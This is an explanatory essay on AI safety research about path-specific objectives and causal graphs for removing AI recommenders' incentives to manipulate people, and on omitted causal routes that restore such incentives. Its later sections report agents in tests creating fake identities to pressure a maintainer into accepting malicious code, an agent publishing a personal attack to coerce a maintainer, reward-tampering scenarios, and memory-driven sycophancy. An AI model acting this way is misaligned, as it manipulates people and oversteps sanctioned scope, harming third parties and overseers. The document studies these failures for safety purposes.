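# Misspecified causal graphs and unmodeled channels of human influence

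## How a causal graph is used to remove an incentive to manipulate

A path-specific objective is a training objective for an artificial agent that excludes any reward an action produces by changing a protected feature of the world, such as a person's opinions. Researchers in AI safety proposed it as a remedy for manipulation. A content recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding what a user already likes or by shifting the user towards tastes that are easier to predict. Ordinary training rewards both. A path-specific objective doesn't count clicks that come from altered tastes, so the agent gains nothing by altering the user's tastes.

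To separate reward by the route it took, a designer needs a causal graph, a drawing of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved that an agent with a path-specific objective has no incentive to control the protected feature. Their proof applies to the graph the designer drew, so whether it holds for a real person depends on how well that graph matches the ways the agent can affect that person.

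### Structural causal models

A causal graph shows only which variables influence which. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that determines its value from its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it) and a random noise term. The noise terms are the only source of randomness in the model, so their values determine all the other variables.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain the machinery with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Write $L$ for the format of the lecture, $N$ for attendance and $T$ for the students' test performance. The format affects attendance, and both format and attendance affect the test:

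$$N = f_N(L, \varepsilon_N), \qquad T = f_T(L, N, \varepsilon_T).$$

An intervention, written $do(L=l)$, replaces the function for $L$ with the constant $l$ and leaves every other function unchanged. Attendance then takes the value $N_l$, which is what attendance would be under format $l$.

Hypothetical values like these can be nested. For example, $T_{N_l} = f_T(L, N_l, \varepsilon_T)$ is test performance when the lecture keeps its actual format but attendance is what it would have been under format $l$. Suppose the lecture took place in a hall and $l$ means online. Comparing $T_{N_l}$ with $T$ then shows how going online would change test performance through attendance alone, excluding any effect of learning from a screen. Path-specific objectives likewise give one variable its actual value and another the value it would have had under a different choice.

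### Instrumental control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and arrows into them show what the agent observes when it chooses. Utility nodes represent quantities, and the agent maximises their expected sum. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, defines these diagrams in much the same way.

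We can use the diagram to work out which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. An older concept, the intervention incentive, covered any variable the agent would gain from setting if it could. Carey and colleagues objected that this is too broad, since a chess program would have an intervention incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it has no way to do so.

The narrower notion that later work uses is the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, introduced. Let $o$ be what the agent observes, $U$ its total utility and $X$ some variable. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some $o$ and some alternative action $a$ for which

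$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,].$$

On the left, $X$ takes the value it would have had if the agent had done $a$, while the agent's actual action affects everything else. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, offers a more intuitive version, in which the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in all other ways. The incentive exists if the copy that works through $X$ affects utility.

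*Agent Incentives* also gives a test that uses only the graph, so an incentive can be ruled out without computing those expectations. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. In the lecture example, attendance lies on such a path. Student illness affects attendance, and the lecturer would be glad to prevent it, but it is not on such a path because no arrow runs to it from the lecturer's decision. *MONA* (2025), which studies a way of training agents on immediate reward and an overseer's approval, applies the same test. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has incentives over all the states and rewards that follow its action, while the *MONA* agent has incentives only over those of the current step.

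A graph with this path "admits" an incentive in the sense that some choice of functions for the graph produces one, though other choices might not. Without the path, no choice of functions produces an incentive, so a designer can rule one out without knowing the strength of any effect. But every absent arrow is a strong claim that there is no direct influence of any size between those two variables. A designer can't avoid such claims by working without a graph, since Everitt and colleagues argue that most kinds of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model.

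### Delicate state

To write a reward that penalises a recommender for manipulating people, someone would have to specify which preferences a user ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues think a reward function is the wrong tool for this. They instead mark off a part of the environment, called delicate state, that the agent should have no incentive to control. Delicate state is subtle, meaning that a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

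A state can be subtle for different reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of political views that anyone is entitled to build into a system. Where a ranking exists, one might not trust the designers to describe it. If the state is the physical implementation of the reward function, a penalty for tampering can't be enforced, because an agent that changes the implementation may also remove the penalty. A trading system rewarded for moving a market price might break the law. Designers may also leave something out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

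Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the incentive to manipulate it. The recommender's reward is calculated only from clicks, but recommendations affect preferences and preferences affect clicks. The graph therefore has a directed path from action to utility through preferences, which meets the graphical test for an incentive.

### The path-specific objective step by step

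Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the environment at each time step $t$ into a robust part $S_t$, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part $Z_t$. In the general case, the action $A_t$ can affect both $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$, each part of the state can affect both parts at the next step, and reward can depend on the action and both parts of the state.

From the time of the decision onward, they then delete every arrow to the next delicate state $Z$ from an action or from the robust state $S$. Deleting only the arrows from actions would leave an indirect path, in which the action changes $S$, $S$ changes $Z$ a step later, and $Z$ changes the reward. They keep the arrows that leave $Z$. In the edited graph, $G'$, the delicate state still affects what happens and the agent can still observe and respond to it, but no directed path leads from the action to $Z$.

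None of this changes the environment, where recommendations go on affecting preferences as before. The edit takes effect in how the designer scores an action. Choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out the value $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that the delicate state would take if the agent did $\bar a$. To score a candidate action $a$, compute the utility it would yield with the delicate state held at $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. Proposition 1 of the paper states that the path-specific objective is, up to an additive constant,

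$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon).$$

Here $\epsilon$ stands for the noise terms and $\pi$ for the policy that the designer assumes for later steps, which is the one the agent currently expects to follow. Fixing the later steps leaves a single open decision, the case to which the graphical test applies. The constant appears because the objective builds on Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect as a difference between the results of $a$ and those of $\bar a$. Subtracting the expected utility of the default lowers every action's score by the same amount, so the ranking of actions does not change.

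In the recommender case, an article's score is roughly the number of clicks it would lead to if the user's tastes developed as they would have under the default. An article scores well if it suits those tastes, but it gets no credit for clicks that come from changing them.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the baseline value $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. They consider a policy baseline the most principled. The designer chooses a trusted default policy, simulates the system under it, and records how the delicate state develops. This requires a good simulator of the whole system. A state baseline replaces the simulation with a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, which is workable if the designer knows that tendency. The simplest source is a fixed state, where the designer records the delicate state at the time of the decision and assumes it stays there, which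 is reasonable if one expects little change.

All three require a baseline value that does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Otherwise the action could influence the baseline, and through it the score, which would restore the path that the edit removed. In the extreme case, the delicate state evolves as it really would under the agent's own policy, and the result is the ordinary objective with its incentive intact. The baseline's accuracy matters less for the incentive. A poor estimate that does not depend on the action still removes the agent's reason to control $Z$, though the agent then optimises for a world that may not resemble the one it acts in.

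A default that the designer fixes in advance avoids a circularity in an earlier proposal, Jessica Taylor's 2016 note *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. The note's method scores the agent's actions against a distribution over the protected variable that the agent's own behaviour produces. In one example, the variable is whether someone presses a shutdown button. If the agent makes ten paperclips, the button is pressed, and an immediate shutdown would then have scored higher. If the agent shuts down, the button is not pressed, and making paperclips would then have scored higher. Neither action is optimal under the distribution it produces, so the only solution is to randomise between the two.

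The method also differs from impact penalties, which compare the world after the agent's action with a baseline world and penalise the agent for the difference. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that a penalised agent still has an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences. It gains by holding them at the baseline, and so might discourage a user from developing new interests. With a path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing by either changing the preferences or keeping them as they are.

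### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulated recommender and in an environment small enough to check by hand. In the small environment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, it arrives late and gets a small reward. A person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river, and the agent can push the person into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

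| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, which earns it 0 + 10 = 10. With the fixed-state baseline, the designer scores each of the path-specific agent's plans as though the person stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short path now scores 0, because the person is treated as still blocking the way. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it and earns 1.

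The lower return is intended, because the reward is assumed to leave out something that matters. To measure what it leaves out, Farquhar and colleagues also computed an "oracle" return in which barging carries a penalty of 11. On that measure, the standard agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. The designer of the path-specific agent did not need to know the penalty, which makes the method attractive when nobody can specify one.

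Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. At the next decision the recorded position is "river", the short path scores 10, and the agent takes it. Its average reward rises to 1.43, and its oracle return is 0.9. The agent will exploit a change in the delicate state that has already happened, even one it caused by accident, but it will not try to cause one. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases. Because they wrote the environment, its graph is correct by construction, so the example can only illustrate the mechanism.

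### What the proof establishes and what it assumes

The proof of Proposition 1 uses the edited graph $G'$, which has no directed path from the action to any $Z_t$. By the graphical test, $G'$ therefore admits no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state $\mathbf{Z}$. A policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the original model is also optimal for ordinary utility in a modified model whose graph is $G'$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over $\mathbf{Z}$.

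Farquhar and colleagues prove only that an agent that is optimal under the objective derived from the edited graph has no incentive over $Z$ in that graph. They suggest reading this as an agent that does not *intend* to affect the delicate state, which goes slightly further than the theorem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. An agent with no incentive over $Z$ may also still change it systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else.

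The result applies to the world only if the graph has the right variables and a complete set of arrows. $Z$ must contain everything about the person that needs protection, because the agent may use anything the designer puts in $S$ as a means. The arrows must include any that arise only because training makes one part of a system depend on another, since the edit deletes only arrows that the designer drew, and the test for an incentive considers only paths made of drawn arrows.

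Someone must also be able to observe $Z$, at least in part, to set a baseline for it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs. If the agent cannot observe all of the delicate state, it cannot compute the objective itself, though a designer who knows the hidden part still can. Finally, the baseline must not depend on the action. The designer has the most control over this requirement, since choosing a baseline is part of building the objective.

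Experiments on the real system cannot fully make up for gaps in this knowledge. Beyond a single time step, path-specific effects are not identifiable from experiments, meaning that no amount of experimental data can determine their size without further assumptions. This is because the robust state at the next step, $S_1$, affects both later reward and the delicate state. The calculation needs the value of $S_1$ under $a$ for its direct effect on reward and the value under $\bar a$ for its effect on the delicate state, and no single run of the world can supply both. In a simulator, a designer can make the extra assumptions that the calculation requires, but the simulator is itself a causal model and has to be correct.

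Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the graph. They list graph discovery among the difficulties of applying it, because a designer has to define the vertices as well as the arrows, which is hard in real settings "where it is unclear how to carve up reality". They add that deciding which parts of the world count as delicate is ethically complicated. Taylor similarly expected that the channel in her own version would be difficult to define precisely in any practical application.

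## What happens when the graph omits a route to the person

Suppose a recommender's designer draws a graph with three variables: the posts the system shows, the user's opinions and the user's clicks. Arrows run from posts to opinions, from opinions to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks. A post may also make the user anxious, or it may reach the user's friends, who then bring it up in conversation. Each of these is an omitted route, a real causal path from the agent's action to a person that is missing from the designer's graph. How an omitted route affects the agent's incentives depends on where it leads.

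Farquhar and colleagues do not work through the consequences of missing arrows, but their Proposition 1 is enough to derive them. Its formula holds the delicate state at its baseline value and lets everything else respond to the action. The derivation below covers missing routes that lead into the delicate state, around it, and into the baseline.

### A route into the protected state

Suppose posts change the user's opinions partly through friends, but the designer drew only the arrow from posts to opinions. This omission does not restore the incentive to control opinions. To compute the score, the designer overwrites the opinion variable $Z$ with its baseline value at every later step, so the number and strength of the routes into $Z$ do not affect the score. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, whether directly or through friends.

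This holds only if the designer replaces $Z$ as a whole. Pearl's general definition of a path-specific effect works arrow by arrow, so inputs along the kept arrows respond to the new action while inputs along the deleted arrows keep their default values. With a complete graph, the two procedures give the same result here. But if the designer uses an existing simulator that includes the influence of friends, and supplies default inputs only along the arrows of a graph that omits this influence, the friends' influence would still respond to the agent's action. $Z$ would then change as a result, and the incentive would return.

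The extra route can harm the user even when the incentive is gone. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to affect it badly, and argue that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only when the delicate state is stable. In their recommender simulation, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences somewhat. A designer who overlooks a route into $Z$ may think $Z$ is more stable than it is.

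### A route around the protected state

Suppose that posts make the user anxious, and that anxious users click more. Let $M$ be anxiety. The formula holds only $Z$ at its baseline, so $M$ takes whatever value the agent's action gives it, and the score includes the resulting clicks. If the designer had included $M$, the edited graph would still have contained the path from action to anxiety to clicks, so by the graphical test it would have admitted an incentive over anxiety. Proposition 1 remains true because it rules out an incentive only over $Z$. The protection does cover any anxiety caused by the changed opinions, because holding $Z$ fixed removes that part too.

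In the same recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues left a route of this kind open on purpose. Users who click on what they see become more loyal, meaning they use the platform more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as something the system may build by giving good service. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences and had no appreciable effect on the drift in loyalty. They intended this result, but it also means that protecting one human state does not protect another that the agent can influence separately.

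A small invented example shows how much an omitted route can matter. Let $Z$ be 1 if a post has changed the user's opinion and $M$ be 1 if the user is anxious, with both at 0 otherwise. Expected clicks are

$$\text{Clicks} = 0.2 + 0.3Z + 0.4M,$$

less 0.1 if the post is alarming, because alarming posts put some people off. An alarming post sets both $Z$ and $M$ to 1. A plain post leaves both at 0, and it also serves as the default action that fixes the baseline.

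| Scoring method | Alarming post | Plain post |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hold opinion at its baseline | 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hold opinion and anxiety at their baselines | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.2 |

Protecting opinion halves the alarming post's advantage, from 0.6 to 0.3, but the agent still chooses it. The user's opinion changes exactly as it would have under the ordinary objective, though the agent now has no incentive to change it and does so only as a side effect of making the user anxious. Anxiety doesn't need to have a strong influence for this to happen, because any effect on clicks greater than 0.1 would outweigh the alarming post's disadvantage.

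Partial protection can also redirect an agent from influencing one human state to influencing another. Suppose the agent can choose between a persuasive post, which changes only opinion and carries no penalty, a frightening post, which raises only anxiety and carries a penalty of 0.2, and the plain post. Without protection, these score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, so the agent chooses the persuasive post. If the designer protects only opinion, the persuasive post's score falls to 0.2 and the others stay the same. The agent then chooses the frightening post, which leaves the user more anxious than they would have been without the safeguard.

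### A route into the baseline

It is hard to keep the baseline independent of the agent's actions when the baseline is a user's original opinions. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the real user's opinions brings no reward. It adds that the model must predict what the original user would click on. If the designer trains the model on users who have been reading the system's posts for months, the model will learn opinions that the system has already partly shaped.

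A baseline contaminated by the agent's earlier influence restores the incentive to manipulate the user if the agent gets credit for scores that use that baseline. Suppose the same numbers apply over two weeks, anxiety is protected, and a changed opinion lasts. The designer records the user's opinion at the start of each week and trains the agent on the sum of the two weekly scores. An alarming post in the first week scores 0.1. The second week's baseline then includes the changed opinion, so a plain post scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The total is 0.6, so manipulating the user scores higher than two plain posts, which total 0.4. If the designer had used the first week's opinion as the baseline for both weeks, the same plan would have scored only 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

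Updating the baseline is not in itself the problem. The agent in the barging example also worked from a newly recorded position at each decision, but its designer scored each decision and all its later consequences against the position recorded just before that decision. So pushing the person into the river could not earn the agent credit through the record made afterwards.

An earlier method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike leaves a route of this kind open. It trains a population of recommenders and moves each one to a different environment at every step, so that a recommender doesn't benefit from changes it has just made to users. But each recommender returns to the same environment after a fixed number of steps, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method weakens the incentive to change users without removing it.

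*Agent Incentives* proposes to keep the posts' influence on users' opinions out of the preference model by training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. Koen Holtman, who designs agents that plan in deliberately counterfactual models of the world, doubts that this is practical. He thinks learning from one post per user would work but would leave very little training data. Designers could instead assume that posts don't affect one another, but he thinks this is false for real users. Designers also tend to estimate opinions by pooling clicks from many people, which makes it hard to distinguish an individual's opinions before seeing the posts from their opinions afterward.

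### What the direct arrow absorbs

In the anxiety example, the alarming post scores 0.5 when the designer protects only opinion. This figure holds if the score includes the effect of anxiety, which depends on where the designer gets the numbers.

Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective in simulation. If the designer writes the simulator by hand and leaves out anxiety, simulated clicks are $0.2 + 0.3Z$, minus 0.1 for an alarming post. With opinion at its baseline, the alarming post scores 0.1 and the plain post 0.2, the same scores as if the designer had protected anxiety too. An agent trained only on this simulator can't learn to exploit anxiety, since no simulated click depends on it. The agent may still make people anxious by accident, and the simulator will predict clicks badly.

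A designer with click logs has good reason to fit a reward model to them instead. Suppose the logs record posts, opinions and clicks, but not anxiety. Every alarming post raises clicks by 0.4 through anxiety and lowers them by 0.1 directly, so the fitted model is

$$\text{Clicks} = 0.2 + 0.3Z + 0.3A,$$

where $A$ is 1 for an alarming post. The true direct effect of an alarming post is −0.1, and the fitted one is +0.3. With opinion at its baseline, the alarming post scores 0.5 and the agent chooses it. Neither the designer nor the agent needs any notion of anxiety for this to happen. To anyone inspecting the model, it looks as if users simply like alarming posts. Scoring live clicks and subtracting the estimated contribution of opinion gives the same 0.5. A hand-written simulator has the same fault if the designer tunes the effect of posts on clicks until it matches the logs.

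This happens because the arrow from posts to clicks stands for every effect of posts on clicks that doesn't pass through another variable in the graph. Latent projection, a standard operation on causal graphs, redraws a graph without its hidden variables. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) defines the new graph as having an arrow from $i$ to $j$ exactly when the old one had a directed path from $i$ to $j$ with no observed variables in between. The path from posts through anxiety to clicks therefore becomes an arrow from posts to clicks, which the designer had already drawn. The designer's graph is correct for its three variables, but it has no separate anxiety path to cut.

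For many purposes, this simplification is harmless. According to *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026), latent projection preserves all the independence relations that the graph implies among the remaining variables, and researchers can estimate the same causal effects with the same formulas. These properties justify dropping variables that are irrelevant to the effect in question. A researcher can ignore anxiety when studying how posts affect clicks, but not when studying whether the agent has a reason to make people anxious. Testing for independence among posts, opinions and clicks won't reveal the missing variable.

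If anxiety also changes opinions, it becomes a hidden common cause of opinions and clicks. Latent projection represents this with a double-headed arrow between opinions and clicks. The structural causal models behind path-specific objectives assume independent noise terms, which rules out such hidden common causes. A fitted model may then attribute clicks to opinions when anxiety caused them.

Separating the effect of opinion from the direct effect of the post also requires data on some users who hold the opinion without having just seen an alarming post. If opinions change exactly when a post is alarming, the logs determine only the sum of the two coefficients, 0.6. A model that assigns all of the 0.6 to opinion fits the logs perfectly, and so does a model that assigns all of it to the post. Once the designer protects opinion, however, the first model scores the alarming post at 0.2 and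 the second scores it at 0.8.

An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives a general version of this problem. It compares two diagrams of the same situation, only one of which has an arrow from a variable $X$ to utility. Both give the same joint distribution over all the variables under every policy, but if $X$ affects utility, only the diagram with the arrow correctly shows an incentive over $X$. Logs from more policies would therefore not help a designer choose between them.

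### Why a missing arrow is the stronger claim

A designer can also draw arrows that don't exist in reality, but this mistake is usually less serious. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that a diagram can show that an agent has no instrumental goal, something it pursues as a means to reward, but not that it has one. An arrow means only that one variable may affect another, whereas the absence of a path means that it can't.

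*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves both when a graph allows an incentive and when it rules one out. To show that a path makes an incentive possible, it constructs a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. This artificial model proves that an incentive can exist, but it is no evidence that the real system has one. Ruling out an incentive requires a proof that covers every model compatible with the graph, and that proof relies on the arrows missing from the graph.

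Epidemiologists use the same kind of graph to decide which variables to adjust for, and they are similarly cautious about leaving out arrows. In *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to using these graphs, an arrow from $P$ to $Q$ means that the researcher suspects $P$ directly affects $Q$ for at least one individual, or is unwilling to assume that it doesn't. Leaving out every path from $P$ to $Q$ means assuming that $P$ makes no difference to anyone's $Q$.

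An experiment that finds no average change in users' anxiety does not justify leaving out the arrow from the posts a recommender shows to anxiety, because the same posts might upset some users and calm others by equal amounts. A recommender that observes individual users could learn which ones the posts upset and frighten only those who click more when they are anxious.

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, recommend including arrows by default, because leaving one out is the stronger assumption. Their review of health research suggests that authors often omit arrows without explaining why. They found 234 articles that used causal graphs, of which 144 made at least one graph available. The median graph contained 46% of the arrows it could have had, and only eight articles cited any evidence for the arrows they included.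 Many of the omissions may be correct, but readers have little basis for judging them.

Drawing too many arrows can also make the objective harder to estimate. A designer who adds an arrow from the robust state to the delicate state as a precaution can no longer determine path-specific effects over several time steps by experiment, even if the real system has no such effect. Protecting a variable that the action does not affect doesn't change any scores, though, as long as the baseline is accurate, because the variable's baseline value then equals its actual value.

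Everitt and colleagues show how a designer can use the arrows missing from a causal graph as a checklist. They analyse an agent that could tamper with its own reward function. One design prevents this by having the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from installing one that gives higher rewards. The design assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other parties can inspect the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate, and then benefit from how they treat it. Some versions also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. If the user reacts when the function changes, the agent could learn something useful from the reaction, which would give it a reason to make the change. Everitt and colleagues write that these assumptions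 "point to real failure modes" and would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

### Splitting up the direct arrow

If a direct arrow hides routes through people, the designer can give each route its own variable and protect that variable too. Holtman argues that a designer who keeps doing this will gradually disable the agent. He uses an example from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, in which a mobile game chooses a player's opponents in order to sell items. A new player who loses to a skilled opponent carrying an expensive item may credit the item for the win and buy it. The designer therefore protects the player's ranking of the items. Armstrong and Gorman devised the example to show that a variable correlated with the ranking can bring the ranking's influence back.

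The more detailed diagram of the game has two channels from the choice of opponent to the player's purchases, one through the player's ranking of items and one through the player's knowledge of the game. Holtman objects that omitting a direct arrow implies there are no other channels. But the game could match the player with someone who is certain to win and steal everything the player owns. The player would then have to buy replacements, even though their ranking of items hadn't changed. A diagram with the direct arrow shows that an agent still gains from arranging the robbery if its designer protects only the ranking.

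The designer could separate gameplay knowledge from the direct arrow and protect it, then do the same for theft, and so on. Holtman points out that each step further weakens the agent's ability to increase purchases. If nothing remained in the direct arrow, the choice of opponent would have no effect on the score. He suggests that choosing opponents with a random number generator would be a less cumbersome way to weaken the agent. The structure of the game also doesn't show the designer when to stop, because the number of variables on a path reflects how much detail the designer chose to include. As Holtman notes, one can always replace a path through a variable with a single arrow, or the reverse, without changing the model's predictions.

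Holtman is right that the direct arrow can hide any number of channels, but what the designer loses by protecting one depends on what it carries. In the anxiety example, protecting both opinion and anxiety reduces actual clicks from 0.8 to 0.2, and all the lost clicks came from manipulation. Gameplay knowledge is a mixed case. A well-chosen opponent can teach a player the game, and the player may buy more because they now enjoy it. Protecting knowledge would remove the agent's reason to teach as well as its reason to mislead. Theft is easy to describe, so the designer can forbid or penalise it without needing a path-specific objective. The difficult channels mix manipulation with real service, so the designer has to give up either some safety or some usefulness.

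*Agent Incentives* concedes that its method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, a difficulty common to all causal models, but argues that the problem is less severe when designing incentives because many of these relationships follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. This is a good argument for the parts of the graph inside the system. Engineers who write a reward function know which inputs it reads, and if they record a baseline before the agent first acts, they know that the agent's actions did not affect it. But even when the reward is computed only from the click log, the designer has to study people to find out why they clicked.

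## Routes to people that deployed agents have and simple graphs lack

The graph in the recommender example has one user and one decision. Farquhar and colleagues simulate a larger system, with ten types of user and many rounds of recommendations, but their agent can only choose articles, and each type's interests change only in response to the articles that type sees. A deployed assistant built on a large language model can act in many more ways, such as browsing the web, sending messages and running code. It may keep notes on a person between conversations, and the people it talks to also talk to each other.

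These abilities open at least five routes to people that a graph of one conversation doesn't contain. Research from 2025 and 2026 documents some of these routes well and others only in part.

### Third parties

An agent can affect someone outside the conversation whose decision matters for the reward:

$$\text{action} \to \text{third party's judgement} \to \text{third party's decision} \to \text{reward}$$

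A designer who wants to protect the user will include the user's opinions in the causal graph but may not think of anyone else. A third party's response then becomes part of the direct arrow from action to reward, as anxiety did in the earlier example.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, came across this route by accident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 test runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol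 took the other two, both in one run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

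A graph of the intended test would run from the agent's commands to the simulated network to the solved challenge. The agent found a longer path, from fake identities to a maintainer's judgement to the challenge. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to act on real people. Designers can easily miss an arrow when a capability they add for one purpose also gives the agent access to people.

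Nobody had trained these agents on path-specific objectives, so the case shows that such routes exist but does not show that the method failed. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, although agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

It is also unclear whether the agents believed their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for AISI, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other developers.

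At least one case occurred outside testing. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into accepting it.

An assistant without tools can also reach third parties through the user. The best evidence comes from a field experiment that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Directional AI Advice*. In June and early July 2025, at a large public hospital in China, they randomly gave half the patients who booked online with certain physicians access to a medical chatbot before the visit. The chatbot was more cautious about medication than about diagnostic tests. It attached a caution to about 70% of its mentions of general medication and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine,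 but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time.

The physicians did not know about the experiment and never saw the chatbot, but their decisions shifted toward its advice. Across 11,666 completed visits, giving patients access to the chatbot lowered the chance of any prescription by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot. For those who did, Chen and colleagues estimate a 27-point drop in the chance of a prescription and a 16-point rise in the chance of a test. The changes were concentrated among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, which is consistent with the chatbot influencing physicians through patients' requests.

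Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt in the advice to guardrails that limit developers' legal liability, so its influence on physicians was probably a side effect. But an agent whose reward depended on what physicians prescribed would have an incentive to use the same path, even if its designer had protected the patient's opinions.

### Stored memory and later sessions

Many assistants keep a summary of what a user has said and add it to later conversations. This creates a route across sessions:

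$$\text{action today} \to \text{stored memory} \to \text{later replies} \to \text{person's opinions} \to \text{later reward}$$

The general graph of Farquhar and colleagues can represent this route. If the designer puts the memory in the robust state, the edit removes every arrow from the memory to the person's later opinions. The graph omits the route when the designer treats each conversation as a complete episode and starts a new graph for the next. A baseline recorded at the start of the second session can then restore the incentive, as in the two-week example. Reading the person's original opinions from the memory profile would make this worse, because the agent may have written the profile.

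Good evidence supports the first half of the route, from memory to replies. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at US colleges, averaging 90 queries each. They then had five models respond to requests for personal advice, with and without this context, and measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user too much. Adding a memory profile raised sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

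*PersistBench* (2026) removed memories from 200 test cases designed to measure sycophancy. All five models tested became substantially less sycophantic, but their failure rate still averaged about 30%. The model that judged the replies could see the memories even when the tested models could not, which may have inflated that rate.

Memory can also set the topic of a conversation. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of stress-management chatbots with 30 people in each group, one chatbot's memory included data from wearable devices. It opened sessions by mentioning the person's bodily signals and linking them to a known source of stress, such as trouble with a manager. In several sessions, it brought up these signals even though the person reported little stress.

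Evidence that memory changes people is much weaker. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, analysed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with summaries of earlier sessions, one with information from an intake survey, or one with no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but memory did not speed this up. Memory also made no significant difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the chatbot or how much they thought they had disclosed.

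However, when Akbulut and colleagues counted the disclosures in the transcripts, the number rose faster in the memory group. If this result is real, memory leads people to disclose more, which gives the system more to remember. But the analysis was exploratory, and the difference in average disclosures, 3.34 against 3.04, was just short of statistical significance after correction. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones, and any that take longer than five days to appear.

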